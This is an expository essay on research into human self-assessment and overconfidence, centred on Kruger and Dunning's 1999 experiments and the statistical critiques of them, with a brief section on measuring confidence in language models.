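# Does judging competence require competence? Human self-assessment research and language models

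## How judgements of one's own competence are measured

Self-assessment is any judgement of one's own performance or ability, such as a student's guess at an exam mark, a driver's opinion of her own driving, or a doctor's sense that a diagnosis is probably right. Psychologists study it as part of metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking and acting on the results. They have long asked people how sure they are of their answers. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, quote an early experimenter, Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy generally rise together but that confidence is not a reliable guide to accuracy. Outside psychology, the field is best known for Justin Kruger and David Dunning's 1999 claim that people who lack a skill also lack the means to notice it. More recently, researchers have begun asking language models similar questions.

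The division of metacognition into monitoring and control comes from Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*. They describe thinking as having two levels. The lower level reads, remembers and solves problems, and the upper level keeps a continually updated model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the lower level to the upper, and control is the flow of instructions back down. Koriat (2007), in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, gives the example of a student preparing for an exam, who reads, fills gaps and memorises while tracking how well this is going and changing course accordingly.

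People control their study poorly when they monitor their learning inaccurately. In one experiment that Nelson and Narens describe, people could study each item on a list for as long as they liked and were told to continue until they were sure they would recall every one. On the test, they recalled 49% of the items. They probably mistook half-learned items for learned ones, though Nelson and Narens add that the role of motivation still needed study.

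A person's report about her own mind can be useful data even when it is wrong. Research on self-assessment collects people's judgements of their own performance and compares them with their actual results. This is like examining a telescope to find out where it distorts, rather than trusting the view through it.

### One answer or a whole test, before or after, score or rank

A person can judge a single answer ("I'm 80% sure it's Canberra"), a whole test ("I got about 14 out of 20") or a general ability ("I'm good at geography"). The broader judgements may not be sums of the narrower ones. *Confidence–performance relationships in prospective and retrospective metacognition across local and global judgments* (Otomo and Kawachi, 2026) cites earlier work in which people's estimates of their performance over a run of trials varied independently of their average confidence in the single trials.

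When a judgement is made also matters. *Metacognition about the past and future* (Fleming, Massoni and colleagues, 2016) describes a student who predicts her success before an exam from what she knows and how she has prepared, then estimates her grade after sitting it. The prediction is in-advance confidence, a probability of success given before attempting the task. The estimate is after-the-fact confidence, given once there is an answer or a piece of work to judge.

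Researchers can ask people to estimate their score or their rank. A score out of 20 depends only on the person's own answers, while a rank in the class also depends on everyone else's, so someone who knows exactly how many questions she got right can still be badly wrong about her rank.

### Three meanings of overconfidence

Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, found that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes he answered five quiz questions correctly but only got three right. Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that one is better than others, as when a student thinks she got the best score in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is excessive certainty about what is true, as when someone is 90% sure that the Nile is between 5,000 and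 6,000 kilometres long, but it is longer. When researchers ask people for ranges that should contain the truth 90% of the time, the ranges are too narrow and contain it less than half the time.

Errors in estimating one's own score and errors in placing oneself relative to others can go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy gave 82 students eighteen trivia quizzes of ten questions each and paid them partly for accurate estimates of their own and others' scores. On the hard quizzes, the students overestimated their scores, believing they had 1.50 correct answers on average when they had 0.71. On the easy ones, they slightly underestimated their scores, believing they had 8.64 when they had 8.86. But they placed themselves too low relative to others on the hard quizzes and too high on the easy ones.

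Moore and Healy explain the reversal by what people know. A quiz-taker starts with an expectation, comes away with a rough impression of how she did, and settles somewhere between them:

estimated score = α × prior expectation + (1 − α) × impression

Here α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less reliable. Suppose she expected 5 out of 10, and her impression after the test is that she got 1, which is correct. With α at 0.25 she estimates 2, which is too high. She has even less information about other people, so her estimate for them stays closer to 5; with α at 0.5 it is 3. She therefore overestimates her score but still thinks she did worse than most. This can happen without vanity, and it means a researcher can find "overconfidence" or its opposite by choosing a harder or an easier test, or by asking for a rank instead of a score.

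About three quarters of the studies of overestimation that Moore and Healy counted asked for confidence in single answers, which cannot show whether people overestimate their chance of being right separately from whether they are too certain about the fact. One classic question was whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. A person who is too sure of "liqueur" makes both errors at once. Asking people about their score over many questions helps separate the two. When used without qualification, "overconfidence" usually means overestimation, which is usually measured as mean predicted success minus actual success.

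### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose Anna answers ten questions, gets six right, and says she is 60% confident in each answer. She is perfectly calibrated, because her confidence matches her success rate. But her ratings don't help anyone identify the four wrong answers. She has no discrimination, which is the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

Ben also gets six right. He says "80%" on five answers, four of them right, and "40%" on the other five, two of them right. His ratings are as well calibrated as Anna's and much more useful. Carla, an example from Fleming and Lau, says "90%" on each of her six right answers and "80%" on each of her four wrong ones. She is far too confident, but her ratings perfectly separate her right answers from her wrong ones.

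| | Confidence given | Mean confidence | Overconfidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 60% on all ten | 60% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 60% | 0 | 0.71 |
| Carla | 90% on right answers, 80% on wrong ones | 86% | 26 points | 1.00 |

The last column gives AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher confidence in 12 of Ben's pairs, the same confidence in 10, and the lower confidence in 2, so his AUROC is (12 + 5) / 24, or 0.71. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

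AUROC stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that engineers and psychologists use for detection problems. To draw it, a researcher picks a confidence cut-off, say 70%, and counts every answer above it as "confident". She plots the share of right answers that count as confident against the share of wrong answers that do, then repeats this for every other cut-off. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer was given higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half.

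A person is strictly calibrated if their confidence matches their success rate at each level of confidence, so about 80% of the answers they mark "80%" should be right. Comparing averages is a weaker test. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the simple case of a person who believes she matched 75% of a set of faces to their names, and did, so she is calibrated for the set as a whole. But suppose someone marks five answers "100%" and five others "20%", and gets three right in each group. His mean confidence and his success rate are both 60%, so his overall overconfidence is zero, even though he was overconfident on the first group and underconfident on the second.

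One reason to keep the two properties separate is that people can choose how boldly to speak. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* points out that a participant is free to use the low or the high end of the scale, and that this choice should not be recorded as a change in ability. *Measuring metacognitive performance* notes that a general preference for high or low ratings does not affect AUROC. If Carla took 30 points off every rating, her overconfidence would almost vanish, but her AUROC would stay at 1.

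A single overall rating does not separate how well a person monitors their own performance from how high they tend to rate themselves. If a man rates his memory 8 out of 10 and then does badly on a memory test, he may be unable to tell his good recollections from his bad ones, or he may dislike giving himself a low mark. Fleming and Lau make this criticism of much of clinical and social psychology, including the 1999 experiments. AUROC, however, tends to rise when the task gets easier for the person, even if their self-monitoring is no better. A measure called meta-d′ is designed to correct for this.

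### What changes once the attempt is over

We can use these measures to test how much a person's self-judgement improves once she has an answer. Fleming and colleagues had 39 people judge which of two circles contained more dots, 200 times each. The participants rated their confidence after each choice and, before every fifth one, also predicted whether they would get it right. They were overconfident to a similar degree before and after choosing, and those who were more overconfident before tended to be more overconfident after. Confidence ratings made after a choice discriminated between right and wrong choices, but the AUROC for predictions made beforehand was indistinguishable from 0.5.

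Otomo and Kawachi found much the same with 26 people looking for a faint target among striped patches. When a participant's after-the-fact confidence in a single trial rose by one standard deviation above her own average, her odds of having been right were 1.8 times as high. For after-the-fact ratings of five trials together the figure was 1.3, and for in-advance ratings of either kind there was no reliable relation. Even so, participants with higher average confidence did better on the task, and this held for the in-advance ratings too. Those ratings carried some information about who was good at the task and little, if any, about which trials would go well. (These participants were underconfident throughout, unlike the dot-counters, which is a warning against treating overconfidence as a constant of human nature.)

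Both experiments held the difficulty steady and asked for the prediction before the participant had seen anything, so they don't show that people cannot predict their own success. Under those conditions, the sensible forecast is one's usual success rate every time, which is Anna's strategy and gives the same AUROC as hers. A student who has read the exam question has more information, but even then predictions may be less accurate than judgements made after answering. Siedlecka and colleagues (2016), in *But I Was So Sure!*, asked people whether a given word solved an anagram and found that confidence ratings were more accurate after the decision than before it. Fleming and colleagues suggest that responding may itself provide a clue to whether the answer is correct.

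### Confidence from a language model

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a question, it computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Chatbots are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) surveys two broad ways to get a measure of confidence from a language model. A user can ask for a number, and the model will write something like "90% confident", which it produces word by word like the rest of its text. Or a researcher can compute a number from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer or from its activations, the internal values it calculates along the way, and the result may differ from the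 number the model writes.

Researchers disagree about whether any of this should be called metacognition. Liu and colleagues report no consensus on what the word means for a language model, and some researchers hold that the apparent self-monitoring only reproduces patterns in the training text. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), covers what a system can do and leaves aside how it does it. It defines confidence calibration as the ability to estimate accurately whether an action will succeed or a response is correct. This approach is enough for measurement, because overconfidence and AUROC are calculated the same way for a student and a program, from a list of confidences and a record of which answers were right.

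Whether judging competence requires that same competence is a question about both people and language models. Seeing that a proof is wrong apparently takes some of the mathematics needed to get it right, so a student or a model without that mathematics would seem poorly equipped to notice the error.

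## Kruger and Dunning's claim and their four experiments

In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that in many fields, the skills needed to do something well are the same skills needed to judge whether anyone has done it well. In their example of grammar, a person uses the same knowledge of the rules to write a correct sentence and to recognise one. If she believes that "between you and I" is correct, she will write it, see nothing wrong when she checks her work, and miss the mistake when somebody else makes it.

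Kruger and Dunning called a lack of skill a dual burden because it makes people perform poorly and also keeps them from noticing. This doesn't explain why poor performers think they did well instead of being unsure. Kruger and Dunning argued that people usually choose the option that seems most reasonable to them. Someone who does this every time, and cannot see that any of her choices was wrong, will assume she did fine.

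Psychologists already knew that beginners judge themselves less accurately than experts do. Beginners at chess, for example, were worse at predicting how often they would need to see a position before they could reproduce it. But Kruger and Dunning knew of no research that had tested whether poor self-monitoring leads to inflated self-assessments. They made four predictions:

- Less competent people overestimate their ability and performance far more than their more competent peers do.
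- They are worse at telling good performance from bad, in themselves and in others.
- They learn less about their own level from seeing other people's work, because they cannot tell when it is better than theirs.
- They can come to see their shortcomings if they become more competent.

The last prediction involves a paradox, as Kruger and Dunning pointed out: people recognise their incompetence by ceasing to be incompetent.

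### Jokes, logic and grammar

All the participants were undergraduates at Cornell University. In the first study, 65 of them rated how funny they found 30 jokes. Kruger and Dunning had sent the same jokes to professional comedians, and eight replied. They dropped one comedian whose ratings did not agree with the others', then scored each student by how closely her ratings matched those of the remaining seven. The students also estimated their ability to recognise what is funny as a percentile, where 50 meant average among Cornell students and 99 the very top.

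Students placed themselves at the 66th percentile on average, although the true average has to be about the 50th. The 16 students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 58th. Those in the top quarter placed themselves too low.

Humour is a doubtful subject for such a test, because a student who disagrees with seven comedians may just have different tastes. Kruger and Dunning recognised this and turned to questions with right answers. In the second study, 45 students answered 20 logic questions from a preparation guide for the American law school admission test, then estimated their percentile for general logical reasoning, their percentile on the test, and their number of correct answers. The 11 students in the bottom quarter again scored at the 12th percentile on average. On average, they placed their general ability at the 68th percentile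 and their test performance at the 62nd, and thought they had 14.2 answers right when they had 9.6.

Popular accounts tend to leave out the group's averages. The 45 students thought they had 13.3 answers right on average and actually had 12.9, but they placed their test performance at the 61st percentile. In Moore and Healy's terms, they overplaced themselves without overestimating their scores.

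The group's average guess was accurate because individual errors cancelled out. Students in the top quarter got 16.9 answers right on average but guessed 14.0, almost the same as the bottom quarter's guess. Across all 45 students, the correlations between self-ratings and performance ran from 0.05 to 0.19, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and none differed reliably from zero. These results fit poorly with the dual-burden account, which implies that skilled people should have a good idea of their own scores.

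In the third study, 84 students answered 20 questions on standard written English. Each question showed a sentence with one part underlined, and the student decided whether to keep that part or replace it with one of four alternatives. This time the students' estimates of how many they had right correlated with their scores (r = 0.54), but they overestimated on average, guessing 15.2 when the true average was 13.3.

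The table compares the bottom and top quarters on the three tests that had right answers. The card test figures are from the fourth study, before any training.

| | Logic (45 students) | Grammar (84) | Cards (140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter: actual percentile | 12 | 10 | 13 |
| Bottom quarter: estimated percentile on the test | 62 | 61 | 53 |
| Top quarter: actual percentile | 86 | 89 | 90 |
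| Top quarter: estimated percentile on the test | 68 | 70 | 79 |
| Bottom quarter: actual number right | 9.6 of 20 | 9.2 of 20 | 0.3 of 10 |
| Bottom quarter: estimated number right | 14.2 | 12.9 | 5.5 |
| Top quarter: actual number right | 16.9 of 20 | 16.4 of 20 | 10 of 10 |
| Top quarter: estimated number right | 14.0 | 16.9 | just under 9 |

In each study the lowest scorers overestimated themselves the most, which is the Dunning–Kruger pattern. The bottom quarters of the four studies contained only 81 people in total, but Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths later repeated the research on a much larger scale in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*.

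### Grading other students' tests

The pattern alone is not enough to establish its cause, so Kruger and Dunning tested their explanation by inviting the bottom and top quarters of the grammar study back four to six weeks later. All 36 students came. Each received five tests that other students had completed. Kruger and Dunning told them, accurately, that the five tests had the same average and spread of scores as the whole group's. The participants estimated how many answers each test-taker had got right, then looked at their own test again and re-estimated their ability, rank and score.

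The top scorers graded other people's grammar tests more accurately than the bottom scorers did. The correlation between the grades a participant gave and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the top quarter and 0.37 for the bottom quarter. Over the five tests, the top quarter's grades were off by a total of 9.2 questions, or about two per test, and the bottom quarter's by 17.4, or about three and a half per test. Still, a correlation of 0.37 suggests that the bottom scorers had some sense of which tests were better.

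Dunning (2011), in *The Dunning–Kruger Effect*, gives the participants' estimates before and after the grading. The top scorers raised their estimated rank on the test from the 70th percentile to the 80th, much closer to their actual rank, the 89th, and also raised their estimates of their general ability. The low scorers' estimates went from the 61st to the 65th percentile on the test and from the 67th to the 63rd for general ability, but neither change was statistically reliable. Although they had looked through a fair sample of their classmates' work, which was on average much better than their own, their estimates became no more realistic.

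Grading a grammar test is very close to taking one, since the grader has to decide which answers are correct. Students who chose wrong answers in the first phase were therefore unlikely to be good at spotting them in the second. The result supports Kruger and Dunning's view that people draw on the same knowledge to answer and to judge answers, but it does not show that low scorers are worse at monitoring their own thinking. A student who does not know a rule can still notice that she is guessing, and the grading task did not measure whether students noticed this.

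### Why top scorers place themselves too low

Kruger and Dunning thought that high and low scorers misjudge their rank for different reasons. Low scorers overestimate how well they did because they do not see their own errors. High scorers know roughly how well they did but overestimate their classmates, because they find the questions manageable and assume that everyone else does too. This is an example of the false-consensus effect, the tendency to assume that other people respond as we do.

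If this is correct, high scorers should estimate their own scores accurately but rank themselves too low. In the grammar study, the top quarter thought they had 16.9 answers right and actually had 16.4, but they placed themselves only at the 70th percentile. Seeing their classmates' mistakes should then lead them to raise their estimate of their rank without changing their estimate of their score, and this is what happened after the grading exercise.

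The logic study fits less well, because its top quarter also underestimated their own scores, by nearly three questions. With only 13 people in the group, the difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Dunning later revised the explanation for high scorers. In an analysis Dunning describes, researchers measured how much weight people gave to their estimates of their own score and of the average score when they judged their rank. The researchers then calculated how people would have ranked themselves if they had known the true figures.

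Low scorers overestimated their rank by 45 percentile points. If they had known their own score, the error would have fallen to 15 points. If they had known the average score instead, it would have risen to 50, because they had also overestimated their classmates' scores. High scorers underestimated their rank by 14 points. Knowing their own score would have reduced the error to 9 points, and knowing the average instead would have reduced it to 8. So low scorers' errors came from misjudging themselves, while high scorers' errors came about equally from misjudging themselves and misjudging others.

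Other research also supports the original idea. Dunning (2022), in *The Dunning-Kruger effect and its discontents*, cites work by Engeler and Häubl on people who did better than average but believed they had done worse. These people erred mainly by overestimating others.

### Ten minutes of logic training

Kruger and Dunning regarded their fourth study as the best test of their explanation because they changed people's competence instead of just measuring it. They used the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle with four cards. For example, the cards might show A, 7, B and 4, with the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The solver has to decide which cards to turn over to test the rule.

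The answer is A and 4. The A breaks the rule if it has an even number on its back, and the 4 breaks it if it has a vowel on its back. The 7 cannot break the rule whatever is on its back, though it is a tempting choice.

In this study 140 students worked through ten such problems and then estimated their ability, their rank and their score. The 37 in the bottom quarter had solved 0.3 problems on average but thought they had solved 5.5. A randomly chosen half of all the students then spent about ten minutes on a training packet that taught them how to test rules of this kind, while the other half did an unrelated task. Everyone then marked each answer on their own test as right or wrong and estimated their ability, rank and score again.

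| Students in the bottom quarter | Trained (19) | Untrained (18) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated percentile, general logical ability | 55, then 44 | 55, then no real change |
| Estimated percentile on the test | 51, then 32 | 55, then no real change |
| Estimated number right, out of 10 | 5.3, then 1.0 | 5.8, then 6.3 |
| Own answers marked accurately, out of 10 | 9.3 | 3.5 |

The trained low scorers still ranked themselves too high, at the 32nd percentile when the group's true position was about the 13th, but their estimates of their scores were now close to their actual scores. The untrained low scorers' estimates became slightly less accurate after they looked over their work. Among the top scorers, the trained participants raised their estimated rank on the test from the 78th percentile to the 87th, and the untrained participants did not change theirs.

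The training came after the test, so it could not have changed anyone's score. It changed how people marked the answers they had already given. Because Kruger and Dunning chose the trained students at random, the training is the likely reason the two groups marked their answers differently. This is good evidence that people can fail to see their mistakes because they lack knowledge of the subject, and can see them once they have it.

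The training experiment is weaker evidence about metacognition. The packet taught a method for finding the right answer, and anyone who knows that A and 4 are correct can mark an old answer of "A and 7" as wrong, whoever gave it. Kruger and Dunning remark that the training confirmed to the top scorers that their reasoning had been correct. Low scorers likewise learned from it that theirs had been mistaken. A list of the correct answers might have had much the same effect, without improving anyone's ability to monitor their own thinking.

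Kruger and Dunning also argued that training had worked by improving "metacognitive skill", which they measured by how many of their own answers people marked accurately. In a statistical analysis of the bottom quarter, people who marked more accurately overestimated themselves less. Once marking accuracy was taken into account, training made no further difference to how much people overestimated themselves.

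But nearly all of these students' answers were wrong. A student who lost all confidence and marked every answer as wrong would have been accurate on about 9.7 out of 10, better than the trained group, without being able to tell a right answer from a wrong one. The measure therefore cannot separate better discrimination from lower confidence. It is also almost equivalent to the student's estimate of her own score. The untrained low scorers thought they had 6.3 right and so 3.7 wrong, and they marked 3.5 accurately. Two such similar measures should correlate, so their correlation reveals little about how the training worked.

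The choice of puzzle also matters, because the card puzzle may be a particularly favourable case for the dual-burden account. A student who misunderstands how to test a rule can get all ten card problems wrong for the same reason, which a short lesson can correct. Most skills take longer to learn and involve many separate pieces of knowledge. Dunning also reports later work suggesting that low scorers overestimate themselves most when they hold a systematic misconception. For example, when asked what £100 will grow to in 20 years at 5% compound interest, some people add £5 for each year and confidently answer £200, when the correct answer is £265. People without such a misconception are more likely to realise that they don't know the answer.

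### The regression objection in 1999

Kruger and Dunning expected critics to say that their graphs showed only regression to the mean. When two measures are imperfectly related, people with extreme values on one tend to have less extreme values on the other. A group selected for very low test scores will therefore tend to have self-estimates nearer the middle, whatever the reason for the imperfect relation. Kruger and Dunning accepted that this virtually guaranteed some overestimation at the bottom, and that people near the bottom of the scale have almost no room to underestimate themselves.

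Kruger and Dunning gave two replies. One was that regression alone should produce errors of similar size at both ends, whereas the bottom quarter's errors were nearly four times as large as the top quarter's. But this reply depends on people's estimates centring on the true average, and in all four studies the average student claimed to be between the 61st and the 71st percentile. When estimates are too high on average, the errors grow at the bottom and shrink at the top.

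The other reply, the training experiment, is much stronger. Regression cannot explain why low scorers who learned the method cut their estimates from 5.3 to 1.0 while similar students who did not learn it raised theirs. Still, we cannot tell from this difference how much of the original pattern came from missing knowledge. The jokes, logic and grammar studies included no training, so regression could account for more of the pattern there.

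### Common misreadings

Kruger and Dunning used "incompetent" to mean less competent than one's peers at a particular task. They said this was a matter of degree and made no claim about how the same people would do at anything else. Their low scorers were students at a selective university who did badly on one test, and a person in the bottom quarter for grammar might be excellent at logic. McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) observe in *Skill and self-knowledge* that popular culture has turned the finding into the idea that stupid people are too stupid to know they are stupid, which Kruger and Dunning did not claim.

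In an interview for Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), Dunning said that the effect concerns everyone, since we are all incompetent at something. He said his biggest regret is that people use it as an insult. He and Kruger had meant the paper to prompt readers to examine themselves.

On each of the three tests in the first table, the top quarter placed themselves higher than the bottom quarter did: at the 68th percentile against the 62nd in logic, the 70th against the 61st in grammar, and the 79th against the 53rd on the card problems. The two groups came closest in the logic study, where their estimates of their test scores were practically equal. Low scorers typically thought they were average or a little better. It is therefore also a mistake to read the studies as showing that the least skilled people rate themselves above experts. The studies compared students only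 with other students, so they contain no direct evidence about how beginners rate themselves against experts.

Kruger and Dunning's introduction quotes Charles Darwin's remark that "ignorance more frequently begets confidence than does knowledge." This quotation has added to the confusion. Aronson points out in *When I use a word . . . . Too much healthcare* that Darwin was discussing people who insist that science will never solve some problem, such as the origin of human beings. He was not writing about how people judge their own abilities.

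Kruger and Dunning also thought that people sometimes recognise their own incompetence, and that a lack of skill is not the only reason they overrate themselves. The other three quarters of their participants overestimated their rank by about six percentile points on average, which Kruger and Dunning acknowledged their account could not explain. They expected their account to apply only when people know enough to come up with an answer that seems plausible. Most people realise, for example, that they cannot translate a Slovenian proverb. Dunning contrasts heart surgery, which few people would volunteer to perform on a friend, with managing a football team, which many fans believe they could do better than the manager.

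The account also depends on what the task requires. In grammar and logic, doing well mostly requires knowing what is right. Sport requires much more than that, so a person can judge a performance, including her own, without being able to produce a good one. A basketball coach may understand the game very well without being able to dunk, and a bad golfer can see where the ball went.

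## How noisy self-estimates and general optimism produce the same graph

Kruger and Dunning answered the regression objection only in part, and it became the main criticism of their work. In *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, McIntosh and Della Sala (2022) explain regression to the mean with dice. Someone who rolls a six will probably roll a lower number next time, because the six was luck, which doesn't carry over to the next roll. In the same way, an athlete who appears on the cover of *Sports Illustrated* after the best race of her life will probably run slower in her next, and some athletes have mistaken this for a curse.

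Regression also happens without luck or repetition, whenever two measures are imperfectly related. If we rank 100 people by height and then by weight, the 25 shortest will not all be among the 25 lightest. On average, the shortest people therefore rank higher for weight than for height, and the tallest rank lower. The imperfect correlation is enough to explain this. Likewise, if we rank people by test score and then by their estimates of their own performance, the lowest scorers will on average rank higher on their estimates than on their scores.

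### The pattern from a straight line

Suppose that where people place themselves among their peers depends on their actual rank like this:

expected self-placement = m + b(X − 50)

X is a person's actual percentile, and m is where the average person places herself. The slope, b, is how much self-placement rises with each percentile point of actual rank. If people knew their rank exactly, m would be 50 and b would be 1. If they had no idea of it, b would be 0. Individual estimates fall above and below the line, and we assume they scatter equally widely at every skill level.

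Suppose m is 65 and b is 0.2 for everyone. A man at the 12th percentile places himself at 65 + 0.2 × (−38), or about the 57th, which is 45 points too high. A woman at the 88th percentile places herself at about the 73rd, which is 15 points too low. The man's numbers nearly match those of the bottom quarter in the 1999 joke study. But here the low scorer has no less insight than the high scorer, because the same rule produced both estimates.

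Each error has two parts. General optimism adds 15 points to everyone's estimate. Weak self-knowledge pulls estimates towards the middle, which adds 30 points to the man's and takes 30 from the woman's. Together, these make his estimate 45 points too high and hers 15 points too low. Hers is closer to the truth only because optimism offsets half of that 30-point reduction.

The line also has the same form as Moore and Healy's rule for combining an expectation with an impression. With these numbers, everyone gives 80% weight to an expectation of being at about the 69th percentile and 20% to their actual rank. In Kruger and Dunning's data, the slope from the bottom quarter to the top quarter is about 0.08 for the logic test, 0.11 for grammar and 0.34 for the card problems.

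Joachim Krueger (a different psychologist from Justin Kruger) and Ross Mueller were the first to make this argument, in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002). They repeated the research and found that none of the measures of insight they tried explained the errors. Once they removed the effect of either regression or general optimism, the errors were no longer lopsided. Their argument became the noise-plus-bias account, according to which everyone's self-estimates are imprecise and, on average, too high or too low.

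This bias is usually the better-than-average effect, people's tendency to rate themselves above most of their peers. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, cite a survey in which 42% of engineers thought their work was in the top 5% among their peers, and another in which 94% of college professors thought they did above-average work. Most people can be above average if a few do very badly, but no more than half can be above the median.

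The account takes the optimism as given and doesn't explain why people know so little about their own rank. One reason could be that they miss many of their own mistakes, as Kruger and Dunning believed. The two accounts differ on whether less skilled people are worse at noticing their mistakes.

### What a hard test does to the pattern

If optimism only raises everyone's estimates, then a task that makes people pessimistic should lower them and reverse the lopsidedness. The table shows the formula's results when b stays at 0.2 and only m changes.

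| Average self-placement (m) | Person at the 12th percentile | Person at the 88th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 65 (the task seems easy) | says 57, error +45 | says 73, error −15 |
| 50 | says 42, error +30 | says 58, error −30 |
| 35 (the task seems hard) | says 27, error +15 | says 43, error −45 |

Burson, Larrick and Klayman tested this in 2006. According to McIntosh and Della Sala, Burson's team made a quiz harder by requiring very precise answers, and people then generally ranked themselves low. The worst performers were fairly accurate and the best greatly underestimated themselves, so the most skilled people now appeared to lack insight. The noise-plus-bias account, unlike the dual-burden account, predicts this reversal.

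Kruger and Dunning replied with three colleagues in *Why the unskilled are unaware* (Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, 2008). They objected that Burson and colleagues had used unfamiliar tasks, such as trivia and a word game, and had deliberately made them seem very easy or very hard. They added that the 1999 tests were not easy. Students got 66% of the grammar questions right on average and 49% of the card problems, and the low scorers still overestimated their rank. This second point is weaker than it looks, because people's optimism depends on how hard a test seems. The card problems are hard, but they have a tempting wrong answer, and a student who falls for it may think they were easy.

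Burson and colleagues' argument was about rank, but Ehrlinger and colleagues had a better point about raw scores. If low scorers also overestimate how many questions they got right, not knowing how their classmates did can't be the reason.

But imprecise estimates can produce this too, through the hard–easy effect, in which people overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones, as they did in Moore and Healy's quizzes. The effect also appears in Magnus and Peresetsky's data from four successive years of a statistics exam at a Moscow college. The students' average prediction stayed between 37.5 and 39.3 out of 100, while the average grade varied from 33.3 to 43.0. In the year with the lowest grades, the students overestimated themselves by about 5 points, and in the other three years they underestimated themselves by about 3 or 4.

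Low scorers found the test hard. If people's estimates differ too little between easy and hard tests, they may also differ too little from one person to another. Low scorers would then overestimate their raw scores, and high scorers would underestimate theirs. So low scorers who overestimate their raw scores are misjudging their own performance and not only their classmates', but they aren't necessarily worse at judging themselves than high scorers are.

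### Luck, and using one score twice

A test score also depends on luck, which we have ignored so far. Suppose two equally skilled students both expect to get 12 out of 20 questions right, which is what someone of their ability would usually get. One is lucky and scores 15, and the other is unlucky and scores 9. A researcher who groups students by score will place the unlucky student among the low scorers, with an overestimate of 3, and the lucky one among the high scorers, with an underestimate of 3, even though both judged their ability correctly.

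McIntosh and Della Sala call this "double-dipping", since the researcher uses a single score both to sort people by ability and to calculate their errors. Feld, Sauermann and De Grip (2017) set out the algebra in *Estimating the Relationship between Skill and Overconfidence*:

score = skill + luck

overestimation = expected score − actual score = overconfidence − luck

In these equations, overconfidence means the difference between a person's real skill and what she believes it to be. Bad luck lowers the score and raises the overestimation by the same amount, so the two will be negatively related even if skill and overconfidence are not. If β is the true change in overconfidence for each extra point of skill, then a researcher who simply compares overestimation with scores will on average get β plus this bias:

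bias = −(1 + β) × (variance of luck ÷ variance of scores)

Suppose skill makes no difference to overconfidence (β = 0) and luck accounts for half the variance in scores. The researcher will still find that overestimation falls by half a point for every extra point scored, but the whole decline will be an artefact.

Ehrlinger and colleagues tried to find out how much of the real pattern comes from luck by studying 124 students who estimated their results straight after a psychology exam. The bottom quarter were at the 15th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 61st, and they estimated their score at 30.4 out of 40 when it was 22.2. The top quarter were at the 87th percentile but placed themselves at the 73rd, and they underestimated their scores by about 2 points.

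Five weeks later the same students took a second exam, and the two sets of scores correlated at only about 0.5. Ehrlinger and colleagues used this figure to estimate how steeply self-estimates would have risen with scores if luck had not affected the scores. The correction reduced the bottom quarter's overestimate of their percentile by only about 5 points, from the 49 points given by the fitted line. Their overestimate of their raw score fell from 8.4 points to 7.2, while the top quarter's underestimate fell from 1.7 to 0.2.

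The correction makes little difference at the bottom because the line was already nearly flat. Students' self-placement rose by only about 0.17 of a point for each percentile point of actual rank. Dividing by 0.52, the correlation between their ranks on the two exams, roughly doubles the slope to about 0.33, still far below 1. Luck was therefore a small part of the pattern, and most of it came from general optimism and students having little idea where they stood.

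Ehrlinger and colleagues found much the same at a university debating tournament, where competitors heard no results until after six rounds. The bottom quarter thought they had won 59% of their debates but had won 22%. The top quarter were also too optimistic, believing they had won 95% when they had won 77%. Judges' scores were fairly consistent from round to round, and correcting them for luck reduced the low scorers' overestimate by only a tenth of a point. In other studies, Ehrlinger and colleagues offered people incentives to be accurate, and low scorers still overestimated themselves, which suggests that they were not simply flattering themselves.

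Ehrlinger and colleagues report making this correction by dividing the slope of the self-estimates by the test's reliability, which makes the pattern smaller, as their results confirm. Feld and colleagues criticise the correction, but they describe it as dividing the relation between overestimation and scores, which would make the artefact bigger. A more serious difficulty is that Ehrlinger and colleagues asked for the estimates after the exam, when students already knew something about their luck, such as whether the right topics had come up. This complicates any correction.

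Feld and colleagues' own study avoids the difficulty. Four weeks before an exam, they asked economics students at Maastricht University to predict their grades on a scale from 0 to 10, with a chance to win a voucher for an accurate prediction. The 67 students in the final sample expected 7.07 on average and got 6.45. Overestimation fell by 0.77 points for each extra grade point a student earned.

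Feld and colleagues then measured skill separately, using each student's average grade from the first year. Those grades were at least eight months old, so they should have been unrelated to luck on the day of the exam. The researchers used them to predict each student's exam grade, then related overestimation to the predicted grade, a method economists call instrumental variables. Overestimation fell by 0.60 for each grade point, instead of 0.77, so luck on the exam had produced a little over a fifth of the original slope. By the formula for the bias, this implies that luck accounted for about 42% of the variance in exam grades.

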